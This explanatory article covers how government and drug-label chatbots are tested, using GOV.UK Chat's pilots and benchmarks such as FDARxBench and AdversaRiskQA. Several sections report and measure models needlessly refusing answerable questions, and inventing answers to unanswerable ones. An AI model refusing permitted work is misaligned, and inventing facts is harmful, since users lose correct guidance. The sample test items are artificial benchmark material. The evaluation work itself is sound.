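The passage that best matches a question may still come from the wrong kind of page. GDS reviewed every document type on GOV.UK and gave the types different weights, so that current, relevant guidance ranks higher. For example, suppose an old press release has a similarity of 0.84 and a weight of 0.7, while the current guidance has a similarity of 0.79 and a weight of 1. Multiplying similarity by weight gives the press release 0.59 and the guidance 0.79, so the guidance ranks first.

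Weights are quick to compute and anyone can read them, but a low weight for press releases will worsen results for the occasional question that only a press release answers. The main alternative is a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and one passage together and scores the match. It can give a low score to a passage about selling a house when the question is about giving one away. But the system has to run it separately on every candidate passage, which takes time. GDS has also tried a cross-encoder, and still describes retrieval as work in progress.

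To tell a search failure from a re-ranking failure, a tester needs questions whose supporting passage is already known. If the passage is missing from the first list of candidates, the search failed, and re-ranking cannot recover it. If the passage was on that list but fell below the cut-off, the problem is in the re-ranking weights or the cut-off.

### Writing the answer

The model receives the top passages with instructions to answer only from them. GOV.UK Chat also instructs the model to ignore its training data. This makes answers from memory less likely, but it can't erase what the model has learned, so testers still have to look for statements that no supplied passage supports.

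GDS gives the model passages in a fixed format and requires its answers to follow a fixed format too. GDS says these formats, together with its instructions to the model, made answers more accurate and complete and prevented made-up links. A simple way to rule out made-up links altogether is to have the model return only the numbers of the passages it used and have ordinary software look up the links.

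GDS first listed the sources so that its own staff could see which pages the system had considered relevant. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that users also opened the sources, for reassurance or further reading, so GDS turned the list into a feature for checking answers. In the same research, some people thought answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, or thought they would spot any errors themselves. After GDS rewrote the introductory messages, just under 80% of participants understood that answers could contain mistakes.

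When GOV.UK doesn't contain a complete answer, the chatbot gives a partial one and directs the user to the closest guidance. This is more useful than a refusal, as long as the reply makes clear what it doesn't cover. For example, a landlord who reads "The guidance I found covers the £1,000 allowance but not mortgage interest" knows what to look up next. If the reply mentioned only the allowance, the landlord might think nothing else was relevant.

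The order of sentences matters too. LITRG's full question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back the heating payment, and the reply opened with a plain "No". That is correct only if the person's total taxable income is £35,000 or less, and someone who also has rental income or savings interest could be over that limit. The reply suggested checking the threshold, but only further down. A safer opening would be "No, as long as your total taxable income is £35,000 or less."

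Builders who want short answers should test whether asking for them reduces accuracy. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, found that general chatbots answered government questions less accurately when researchers made them more concise. Those chatbots could draw on sources other than GOV.UK, so accuracy may fall less in a system that uses only supplied passages. Even there, a model can easily leave out an exception when it shortens an answer.

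### Checking the answer before release

GOV.UK Chat has two layers of automatic checks, called guardrails. The first blocks inappropriate questions. The second sends the finished answer back through a language model to check for advice, unsuitable language or tone, and poor quality. The user sees the answer only if it passes. During the two pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and GDS reports that the guardrails stopped all of them.

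To catch omissions, a check has to start from the supplied passages. A model lists the conditions, exceptions and thresholds in them, then looks for each one in the answer. Checking each statement in the answer against the passages isn't enough, since every statement may be correct even when a threshold is missing. A check for tone or advice won't notice the gap either. Starting from the passages tends to flag details that don't concern the user, so someone has to decide which kinds of omission are serious enough to hold an answer back. This method also misses any exception that the search didn't find.

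Each check takes time, and GOV.UK Chat needed an average of 10.7 seconds per answer. GDS had 144 people compare four speeds and three ways of displaying a response, and their satisfaction rose when answers came faster. Streaming would shorten the wait by showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest. But a check on the whole answer can't finish until the model does, and by then the user may have read a misleading first line. GDS says it would have to redesign some guardrails before introducing streaming. For questions about tax or medicines, waiting a few more seconds for a checked answer seems better.

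### What the pilots measured

The first public pilot began in 2024. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that the chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o and that 30 GOV.UK pages for businesses linked to it. The second pilot put the chatbot in the government's app and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
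| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 in four weeks |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

GDS also timed 99 people on five tasks each in the web pilot, and 15 others kept diaries for a week.

The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS says failed answers often deal with only part of the question. The remaining 10% therefore includes many partial answers as well as false statements, but GDS doesn't give the proportions.

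GDS credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better models. Between the prototype and the app, it changed the model, the text splitting, the search and the instructions, and the users also changed. A builder therefore can't tell from the 14-point gain how much any one change contributed.

Users' opinions changed much less. In the 2023 trial, nearly 70% of 157 respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app pilot, 73% found them useful and 64% were satisfied. The pilot had only 45 responses, which puts the margin of error on the 73% at about 13 percentage points either way, so the surveys show no clear change.

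If the 90% accuracy rate covers only questions that got an answer, then with an 88% answer rate, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, about 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 get none.

The two pilots together took 26,508 questions. If the chatbot had answered them all and the 10% rate had held throughout, about 2,650 answers would have fallen short. Excluding the 12% of questions that went unanswered lowers that to about 2,330. Both figures are probably too low, because most of the questions went to the earlier web version. If that version had performed at the 76% benchmark, the total would be nearly 6,000. However, some questions were outside the chatbot's scope and should have gone unanswered.

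The government hopes the chatbot will handle many more queries. Trendall reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries. If it answered 50,000 queries a day at 90% accuracy, about 5,000 people a day would get a wrong or incomplete answer.

### After the launch

GDS made the chatbot available to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. GDS reported in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that performance matched the recent pilot. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, so most of them had not tried the chatbot.

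Within days, Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer, told The Times that some of the answers were misleading. According to Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, the newspaper reported mistakes about capital gains tax and tax-free childcare, a scheme that tops up what working parents pay for care.

Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) gives a fuller account of the childcare exchange in The Times. The question was how a £1,000 rise in income from £99,000 would affect a person's eligibility. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit that affected them at that level. In fact, a parent loses eligibility once their expected adjusted net income goes over £100,000. Adjusted net income is taxable income from all sources, minus certain reliefs such as some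 pension contributions.

The conclusion may have been right, because £99,000 plus £1,000 is exactly £100,000, which is not over the limit. But one more pound of income, such as savings interest, would end the person's eligibility, and the reported answer gave them no reason to check. A better reply would be: "Yes, if your adjusted net income stays at or below £100,000. Savings interest and other taxable income count towards it, so it's worth checking your total."

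The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then responsible for GDS, disputed Neidle's description and said the chatbot had responded appropriately to his questions, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. The department has a point if he had no other income, but an answer about eligibility that leaves out the limit fails GDS's own completeness criterion.

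Independent tests found similar faults. When LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot said it would not. The tax authority generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax. The chatbot did correctly explain that £5,000 of bank interest was below the £10,000 at which savings income requires a tax return, and that other circumstances could still require one. LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than GDS's.

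Which? got a good, detailed answer about Making Tax Digital, the new system of digital tax records and reports. But a reply about rental income left out that landlords must choose between claiming the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. It also left out that Making Tax Digital now applies to landlords who earn more than £50,000.

In the childcare and winter fuel questions, the user mentioned one kind of income, but the rule depends on a total. The same problem could affect any benefit with an income test. GDS should be able to tell from its logs whether the search missed the passage with the threshold or the model received it and left it out. A missed passage calls for better splitting or search. If the model left the threshold out, it needs an instruction to state any threshold along with what counts towards it.

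GDS rules out fixes for individual questions because the chatbot covers too many subjects for them to work. This is sensible for a service of its size, but a charity whose assistant covers only childcare could include the £100,000 limit in every answer about eligibility.

Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". Bearing & Course Advisory objects that a person on a helpline can ask about other income or pass the caller to a specialist. It also points out that a 90% average doesn't show whether the chatbot fails on trivial questions or on ones about tax and visas. Publishing accuracy by topic, with a separate count of omissions that change what the user should do, would help answer the objection about averages.

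GDS still expects users to guard against mistakes. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, published in August 2026, refers to a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy" and emphasises the links for checking answers. Some risk is unavoidable, but 10% is not obviously small, and many of the failures are partial answers that a clarifying question or a stated condition could have prevented. GDS is also working on a way to hand users over to departmental staff, because some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their records.

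## Writing test questions from the text and running them with and without it

GDS tested GOV.UK Chat on questions that people asked in its pilots. Such questions are realistic, but someone has to look up the right answer to each one, and a rare, dangerous question may never come up. A tester can instead write questions that the official text answers. Each test item then consists of a question, a reference answer and the passage that supports the answer.

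### Making an item

A good passage to start from contains something people get wrong, such as a dose, a deadline or an exception. The tester writes the question the way a person would ask it. For example, people ask whether they can "double up" on a painkiller, but labels word this differently. If the question borrows the passage's words, a word search will find the passage more easily than it would in real use.

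The reference answer should contain everything a correct reply needs, including any condition that changes what the person should do, but no extra detail, because a grader could fail a good reply for leaving it out. The tester also records the document, the section, any other sections that repeat the fact, the date of the edition and the date someone last checked it.

Experts in the field should then reject the useless questions. For FDARxBench, their test on drug labels, Xiong and colleagues asked three FDA reviewers to rate 50 draft questions. Pairs of reviewers agreed 88% of the time on whether a question was worth keeping. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.72. In the published ratings, 21 questions were relevant, 12 partly relevant and 17 irrelevant. One rejected question was about the role of "HealthMart" in patients with an enzyme deficiency,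 and the reviewer wondered whether HealthMart was a drug. Another question, rated partly relevant, linked two unrelated facts by asking why pharmacies must store raloxifene at room temperature despite its being unsafe in pregnancy.

These reviewers, who assess applications for generic drugs, also rejected questions that patients might well ask. One was about side effects from taking the emergency contraceptive Plan B more than 72 hours after sex, which is outside the labelled use. Another was about taking rizatriptan with Symbravo, a migraine medicine. The reviewer found it unclear because Symbravo already contains rizatriptan. This is a good test question for a public assistant, because a patient who asks it may be about to take the same drug twice. Developers of public assistants should include pharmacists or helpline staff among their reviewers.

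### Six items from one label

The label for Tylenol Extra Strength, an American over-the-counter painkiller, is short enough to use as an example. Each caplet contains 500 mg of acetaminophen, which many countries call paracetamol. The figures below are from Tylenol's website on 4 December 2026. The question about two products also uses a cold-and-flu caplet sold by Target, which has 325 mg of acetaminophen per caplet and a limit of ten caplets in 24 hours.

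| Kind of item | Question | Reference answer | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | How long should I wait between doses of Extra Strength Tylenol? | Six hours | Directions |
| Sum across two products | In the past day I've had six Extra Strength Tylenol and four of these cold caplets. Is that too much? | Yes. That is 4,300 mg of acetaminophen, above the 4,000 mg in the liver warning. Take no more, and get medical help or call Poison Control now | Active ingredients on both labels; Tylenol's liver and overdose warnings |
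| Exception | My doctor told me to take eight Extra Strength Tylenol a day this week, but the box says six. Is that allowed? | Yes. The limit of six has an exception for a doctor's instructions. Take nothing else that contains acetaminophen | Directions; "Do not use" |
| Two sections | I'm on warfarin. How many Extra Strength Tylenol can I take for a headache? | Ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking any. The usual dose is two every six hours, up to six in 24 hours | Warnings; Directions |
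| Unanswerable | Can I take ibuprofen between doses of Extra Strength Tylenol? | The label doesn't say. Ask a pharmacist | None |
| False premise | I've had six Extra Strength Tylenol today. The limit is eight, so can I take two more tonight? | No. The limit is six in 24 hours unless a doctor says otherwise | Directions |

The total is 6 × 500 + 4 × 325 = 4,300 mg. The person has stayed within the daily limit on each box, so an assistant that checked the two products separately would find nothing wrong. The Tylenol label also says not to take it with any other drug that contains acetaminophen. A tester could reasonably accept a reply that gave that rule and the urgent advice without the total.

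The label gives two daily limits. Six caplets come to 3,000 mg, but the liver warning starts above 4,000 mg. Citeline's *OTC Acetaminophen Label Guidance For Liver Warning Clarifies Ingredient Specifics* explains that FDA guidance lets companies separate the maximum for the ingredient from the dose of a particular product. "What's the most acetaminophen I can take in a day?" is therefore a poor test question, because it has two defensible answers. Asking how many caplets of a named product one can take in a day removes the ambiguity.

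A person could have picked up the false premise from a real label. The sample label in NYC Health's *Understanding Nonprescription Medicine Labels (#1)* (2016) gives eight 500 mg gelcaps as the daily maximum, and someone with an old box or another brand may be reading the label correctly. The question must therefore name the product and the edition, and a particularly good reply would suggest checking the box. Tylenol's website warns that its information may differ from a customer's packaging.

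Some questions seem to need two sections but need only one. Suppose someone who has had a fever for five days asks whether they can keep taking the caplets because the Directions allow ten days. The Warnings alone answer this, because they include an instruction to stop and ask a doctor when a fever lasts more than three days. A quick check is to cover each section in turn and see whether the question is still answerable.

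An unanswerable item is one that the supplied text can't answer. Other reliable sources do discuss taking ibuprofen with acetaminophen, so a model answering from memory shouldn't lose marks for discussing it. Testers should use unanswerable items only when they have told the assistant to stick to the label.

### Why run the same item three ways

If an assistant gets the warfarin question wrong, testers can't tell what to fix from that answer alone. They can narrow down the cause by asking the question without the document, with the full document, and with only the supporting passages.

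| Closed-book | Full document | Passage supplied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model needs the text and can use it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model didn't find the passage in the document |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model misread the passage, or the reference answer is faulty |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Other parts of the document misled the model, or it declined needlessly |
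| Right | Right | Right | The item doesn't show whether the model used the text |

Over many questions, the gain in accuracy from giving the model the full document shows how much the text helps. The further gain from giving it only the relevant passage shows how much accuracy it loses by having to find that passage. The remaining errors are mostly failures of reading or reasoning, along with faults in the questions and the grading. For a system that searches a collection, the tester should add a run with the passages the search returns.

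When a model answers a question correctly every time, a tester can change the relevant figure in the supplied text, for example from six caplets to five. If the model still replies "six", it is answering from memory. The altered copy must never reach the live collection.

### What FDARxBench found

Xiong and colleagues excluded products such as creams and inhalers, drew their 700 labels at random from the rest, and split them into passages at the subheadings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote most of the questions and reference answers from one passage or a pair. Simple rules then removed malformed items, such as questions that didn't name the drug. The same model checked whether the passage supported the answer, whether the question was relevant to the FDA's work and whether it was well formed. On the 50 questions the reviewers rated, the relevance check kept 97% of the acceptable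 ones, but the reviewers had rejected about a quarter of the questions it kept.

This produced 17,223 items: 9,888 that need one section of a label, 3,400 that need two and 3,935 that the label can't answer. To make an unanswerable item, the researchers put a medical term that wasn't in the label into a template and had a model rephrase the question. This method is easy to automate, but it misses unanswerable questions whose terms do appear in the text, like the one about ibuprofen. Tylenol's web page mentions ibuprofen in its advertising copy but doesn't answer the question, so a word check on the page would have excluded it.

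The table gives accuracy in per cent. All ten models have since been succeeded by newer ones.

| Model | One section: closed-book | Full label | Passage supplied | Two sections: closed-book | Full label | Passages supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 50 | 78 | 0 | 26 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24 | 53 | 80 | 39 | 42 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9 | 50 | 78 | 15 | 34 | 68 |
| Qwen3 14B | 20 | 52 | 80 | 39 | 42 | 79 |
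| Qwen3 32B | 19 | 53 | 79 | 37 | 47 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 53 | 78 | 27 | 37 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 56 | 79 | 39 | 43 | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 | 51 | 81 | 44 | 46 | 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 55 | 81 | 52 | 46 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 | 54 | 82 | 45 | 42 | 81 |
| Average | 22 | 53 | 79 | 34 | 40 | 74 |

With the full label, the largest models scored only a few points higher than the smallest on one-section questions. Giving a model the right passage raised its accuracy far more than switching to another model did.

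In the full-label run, the researchers asked for citations and also gave the models a set phrase for declining. That phrase may explain much of the drop from 79% to 53%. On average, the models answered about 53% of the one-section questions correctly in that run, declined 17% and got 30% wrong. With the passage alone, they failed on about 21%. Needless refusals could therefore account for up to 17 of the 27 points lost on one-section questions, and 28 of the 34 lost on two-section questions. Having to search may well have caused many of these refusals, but a cleaner comparison would give the models the same way to decline in every run.

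This may also explain the odd result that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did better on two-section questions with no label than with the whole label. With the label, they declined 31% and 37% of those questions, respectively. In the closed-book run, they were not told they could decline, and a guess could earn credit.

Without the text, two-section questions were also easier than one-section questions (34% against 22%), although they were harder with it. Some of them probably gave away part of the answer. The instructions for writing them included, as a good example, a question about why women must not take a certain osteoporosis drug in pregnancy, which already contains the main fact. Others were artificial, such as a published example that asks for the peak blood level of a stimulant "compared to" the strength of the solution in the bottle.

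GPT-4o-mini's score of 82% on two-section questions with the passages is also suspect. It beat larger and newer models, but it had written both the questions and the reference answers. A tester who uses a model to draft questions should avoid ranking that model on them, or at least have people write a comparison set.

Accuracy was lower on longer labels and on those with more passages (a rank correlation of −0.45) or tables (−0.35), though these factors overlap because longer labels have more of both. The researchers removed tables that software couldn't reliably turn into text, so the test may be a poor measure of how well a model reads a complicated dosing table.

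A test of general medical knowledge can't replace this kind of test. Across the ten models, scores on two-section questions had a correlation of −0.41 with scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Ten models are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but models with higher MedQA scores showed no sign of being better at combining parts of a label.

### Finding and citing the passage

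The researchers also tested search separately. The table shows the percentage of needed passages that each method ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten.

| Search method | One section: first | Top 5 | Top 10 | Two sections: first | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 56 | 75 | 80 | 36 | 78 | 88 |
| Similar meaning (cosine) | 42 | 68 | 75 | 29 | 67 | 79 |
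| Similar meaning (ReContriever) | 22 | 46 | 59 | 18 | 44 | 59 |

A two-section question needs two passages and only one can rank first, so no method could score above 50% in that column. If a search finds each passage 88% of the time and the misses are independent, it finds both, as an answer requires, only 77% of the time (0.88 × 0.88).

Word search beat both methods based on meaning, and the hybrid described earlier improved on it by only a point or two. This result may not hold for questions from the public, because the model wrote the test questions from the passages and tended to reuse their terms. Builders should repeat the comparison with questions in their users' own words.

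To score citations, Xiong and colleagues compared the passages a model cited with those used to write the question. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of cited passages that are on the recorded list) with recall (the share of the recorded list that the model cited):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that cites three passages, including the only recorded one, has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.5. The average F1 was 0.50 for one-section questions, where Claude Sonnet scored highest at 0.53, and 0.39 for two-section questions, where Claude Opus scored highest at 0.46.

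The paper acknowledges that labels repeat key facts, so an F1 of 0.5 could mean careless citation, or it could mean citing the right passage plus two that repeat it. The paper suggests recording every acceptable passage for each question. That would take more work, but without it a builder can't tell from the scores how often a cited passage fails to support the answer.

Narrow reference answers cause a similar problem. The model wrote each one from a passage or two, and the grading rules fail a reply that adds specific clinical facts not in the reference answer. A model with the whole label can find a relevant exception in another section and, as the paper acknowledges, its more complete answer could be marked wrong. This would affect the full-label run most, so the 53% probably understates how often the replies agreed with the label. The grading model also disagreed with people on some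 answers.

### Invented answers and needless refusals

The next table covers the full-label run and lists the models by how often they needlessly declined two-section questions. "Invented answers" are replies to questions whose answers weren't in the label.

| Model | Needless refusals, one section (%) | Needless refusals, two sections (%) | Invented answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 17 | 22.6 |
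| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 18 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | 19 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 17 | 21 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20 | 31 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 33 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 34 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 21 | 35 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 37 | 1.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 20 | 37 | 0.6 |

The four models that declined to answer least often also invented the most answers, but the relationship is loose. Llama 3.1 8B declined almost as rarely as Claude Opus but invented about a tenth as many answers. Llama was far from the most accurate model, so a builder can't choose a model only by how often it declines.

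The mix of questions matters as well. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 questions, of which 900 are answerable from a single section and 100 aren't answerable. At these rates, Claude Opus would needlessly decline about 100 and invent about 23 answers, while GPT-5.2 would needlessly decline about 186 and invent one. Choosing GPT-5.2 would avoid about 21 invented answers but add 86 needless refusals. That may be worthwhile for drug doses, as long as the people who get a refusal can easily reach a pharmacist, but it wouldn't be for the opening hours of a tax office.

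Most of the unanswerable questions in FDARxBench were easy to recognise because they were about a term that the label never used. Questions that a label only partly answers are harder, and FDARxBench lists them as future work. Models could therefore invent answers more often on real questions than they did on the benchmark.

### Testing false premises

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models correct mistakes in the question, which FDARxBench was not designed to do. It has 400 items, 200 on health and 100 each on finance and law, half of them basic and half advanced. For each item, the researchers took a true statement, had GPT-5 write a false version, put "As we know" in front of it and added a question. The models answered closed-book. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether someone reading the reply would realise that the premise was false. Its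 verdicts matched human ones on 90–95% of a sample.

Some replies were blank, repeated the question or contained stray instructions. The researchers first counted these as failures, then recalculated the scores without the 175 of 400 items on which at least one model gave such a reply.

| Model | Premise corrected, all items (%) | Unusable replies | Premise corrected, remaining 225 items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
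| Qwen3 4B | 69.3 | 77 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 78.2 | 40 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 73.3 | 94 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.0 | 7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.5 | 3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 0 | 91.4 |

The percentages are averages of the six sets of items, so each set has equal weight. Filtering moved Qwen3-Next from third place to first, although that model had produced the most unusable replies. Many of the removed questions were about subjects such as pregnancy, mental health or police powers, on which the models may have been especially cautious. The figure for all 400 items is therefore the better guide for someone choosing an assistant, since a blank reply does not correct a user's mistake. However, some of the blanks may have come from formatting problems in the test, which a builder could fix.

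Before filtering, the models corrected an average of 92% of the false premises in basic finance questions but only 65% in advanced health questions. In law, they did better on advanced questions (76%) than on basic ones (70%), perhaps because training data contains many popular legal myths. GPT-5 scored highest on almost every set, but it had also written the questions.

The false premises that models most often left uncorrected show a weakness in the test's design, which is that it partly measures how readily a model volunteers a correction the person may not need. All six models failed an item that wrongly called the cash-to-revenue ratio a common measure of solvency and then asked what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. A reply can answer that question correctly without mentioning the mistake. By contrast, every model passed an item that claimed milk protects against prostate cancer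 and then asked how diet affects the risk, a question whose correct answer contradicts the premise.

In the Tylenol item and the £25,000 ISA question that Which? asked, the answer depends on the false premise, so a reply that doesn't correct it will lead the person to do the wrong thing. Testers of official guidance should mostly write items like these, and should vary the opening, because people seldom introduce their mistakes with "As we know". They also need reference answers from official texts. This test took its facts from medical fact-checks, finance textbooks and accepted answers on a legal question-and-answer site.

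Szelestey and colleagues also checked whether a false premise made the rest of a reply less accurate. For Qwen3 30B, the only model they tested this way, the average number of correct facts per reply was almost the same with the premise (7.70) as without it (7.65). In health, it fell from 9.28 without the premise to 8.48 with it.

### Leaked and expired items

Once a tester publishes questions, they can end up in the training data of later models. There is nothing wrong with a model learning the official text, but if it has learned the questions with their reference answers, its score no longer shows how it would handle a new question. Xiong and colleagues used their closed-book run partly to look for such leakage, and the low scores suggested that the models hadn't memorised the labels. The researchers have since released the benchmark and acknowledge that this increases the risk for future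 models.

A later rise in closed-book scores could mean that models know more about drugs or that they have memorised the test. To find out which, a tester can write new items from the same labels. If a model gets 80% on the published items and 55% on equally difficult new ones, it has probably memorised some of the published items. Testers usually keep some items private and use them only for final decisions, because repeatedly adjusting an assistant until it passes the same items also makes its score misleading.

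Deliberately training a model on part of a test is fine if the rest is kept separate. In the announcement for the FDA webinar *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026), Russ Altman, a co-author of the benchmark, describes training an openly available model on a fraction of the questions and testing it on the rest. All questions drawn from the same label should go in the same set. Otherwise, a test question could cover a fact the model learned from a training question.

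Test questions can also become unusable when their source text is no longer available. *AskFDALabel*, by Wu, Xu and colleagues, tested a system that finds a drug's label in an FDA database and has a model answer from it. Its results closely matched earlier classifications by people, with F1 scores of 0.984 for drugs that can harm the liver, 0.929 for drugs that can harm the heart and 0.911 for lists of side effects. But the system couldn't retrieve labels for 18 of the 226 drugs (8%) in the liver test because the products had been discontinued.

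A change in a label is harder to spot. The reference lists of side effects dated from 2017. The system scored 0.911 when it worked from the original text, but at best 0.870 when it started from the drug's name and fetched the current label. Some of that drop may come from label changes since 2017, so the system could have been right where the reference list was out of date.

The Tylenol questions could become outdated in several ways. After President Trump warned against using Tylenol in pregnancy, the FDA began the process of changing the label. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tylenol Warning Kicks Off Label Change Drugmaker May Fight* explains that the public has at least 45 days to comment on a proposed change and that the manufacturer can dispute the final order. In December 2026 the label on Tylenol's website still included the instruction that pregnant women ask a health professional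 before use. Because the process is long, testers can mark a question for review as soon as the FDA publishes a proposal, before the label changes.

Brands can also have different labels while a proposed requirement is pending. The FDA has recommended since 2017 that over-the-counter acetaminophen carry a warning about severe skin reactions, and in June 2024 it proposed requiring the warning (FDA, 2024). Tylenol's label has it, but a tester can't assume that every other brand's does.

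New products can make an old question ambiguous even if nobody changes the original label. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approves First OTC Acetaminophen–Naproxen Combination for 12-Hour Pain Relief* (2026) reports the July approval of Tylenol with Naproxen, which people take every 12 hours. The answer to a question about how often to take "Tylenol" now depends on the product, so the items above always name Extra Strength.

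Xiong and colleagues released FDARxBench as a frozen snapshot, with identifiers for each label so that later versions can track revisions and withdrawals. A frozen set suits comparisons of models over several years, provided each model receives the old labels. Testing an assistant connected to current labels requires a second set that changes with them. When a label changes, the tester should retire the old item and write a new one, because editing the reference answer would make last year's scores impossible to interpret.

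## Grading the answers

The choice of marking scheme can change which assistant looks best, even when the answers stay the same. Suppose a parent with an income of £99,000 asks how Tax-Free Childcare works, and the reference answer contains six facts:

1. The parent pays for childcare through an online account.
2. The government adds £2 for every £8 the parent pays in.
3. This top-up has a quarterly limit.
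4. The money can go only to a registered provider.
5. The parent must confirm every three months that they still qualify.
6. A parent loses eligibility if their expected adjusted net income goes over £100,000.

An assistant correctly gives the first five and leaves out the sixth. If the parent then gets a £2,000 bonus, they may lose the top-up without knowing there was a limit.

### One verdict for the whole answer

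The simplest scheme gives each answer a single mark. In FDARxBench, a test on drug labels by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-5.1 marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong or missing dose, frequency or threshold makes an answer incorrect. For example, the label for the diabetes drug saxagliptin sets a dose of 2.5 mg once a day for people with poor kidney function. A reply that gives everyone the standard 5 mg is marked incorrect, and a reply of "I don't know the dose" is marked not attempted.

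The childcare answer would fail under rules like these and under GOV.UK Chat's accuracy standard, which requires an answer to include all necessary details.

If each answer gets a single pass or fail, one wrong dose fails it even when nine other statements are correct. But an answer that leaves out one important condition gets the same mark as one that doubles the dose, so the score doesn't show how dangerous the errors are or what to fix. Graders also have to decide which omissions are serious enough to fail an answer, and they may disagree.

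### Checking claim by claim

The alternative is to split an answer into separate claims and check each one. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, do this for CitizenQuery-UK, a test of questions about British government services. If the reference answer holds K facts, the assistant makes K′ claims and the reference supports S of those claims, then

precision = S / K′

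recall = min(S / K, 1).

As with citations, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. For the childcare answer, K is 6 and both K′ and S are 5, so precision is 5/5 = 1, recall is 5/6 = 0.83 and F1 is 0.91. An answer that gave the income limit but left out that the account is online would also score 0.91, although that omission would hardly matter.

Another weakness of the recall formula is that it counts supported claims instead of the reference facts they cover. If the assistant adds that the top-up equals a quarter of what the parent pays in, which restates fact 2, S and K′ both rise to six and the answer gets a perfect F1 with the income limit still missing. The researchers chose this measure partly to penalise repetition, but repeating a correct claim raises the score until S reaches K.

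Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, avoid this problem by checking whether the answer covers each reference fact in turn, so an answer gets no extra credit for repeating fact 2.

Claim checks can also produce a single verdict on the whole answer. In *Trustworthiness in Medical Product Question Answering by Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper from Amazon, Lopez-Martinez had a model compare claims about prescription drugs with the whole FDA label. An answer counted as defective if even one claim contradicted the label. This method catches a wrong statement in a long answer but misses omissions.

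Such a rule also needs a very accurate judge. On 906 claims that a person had marked, the model correctly flagged 81% of the unsupported ones, and its overall figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the supported ones. The answers in the study averaged 28 claims. If the model's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one claim in roughly half of all flawless answers of that length.

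### Required facts and severity weights

Before seeing any answers, a tester can decide which facts an answer must include. For someone with an income of £99,000, the limit is one of those facts, so an answer that omits it fails, even if the rest is good.

A less drastic method is to give some facts more weight:

weighted recall = weight of the facts covered / weight of all reference facts.

Jafari and colleagues use this formula with weights from a model that rates how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic. Neither rating measures harm. A warning about a rare allergy may be marginal to a question about how a medicine works, but its omission could be the answer's most dangerous flaw. For official guidance, experts should weight each fact by the harm that leaving it out could cause the user. NOHARM, a test of medical advice, also grades by the severity of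 possible harm.

The table gives the income limit a weight of 5 and every other fact a weight of 1.

| Measure | Answer without the income limit | Answer without "online account" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Weighted recall | 5/10 = 0.50 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| F1 with weighted recall | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Verdict if the income limit is required | Fail | Pass |

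False claims need weights too. *MAD-Fact* (2025) defines weighted precision as the total weight of the true claims divided by the total weight of all claims in the answer. A reply with nine correct background statements and one dangerously wrong dose has an ordinary precision of 0.9. If the dose has a weight of 10 and the other claims 1 each, precision falls to 9/19 = 0.47.

Weighted scores are still averages, so enough minor facts can hide a serious omission. If the reference contained 20 minor facts instead of five, an answer that left out the income limit would still have a weighted recall of 20/25 = 0.8. It seems better to require any fact whose absence could seriously harm someone, and to weight the rest.

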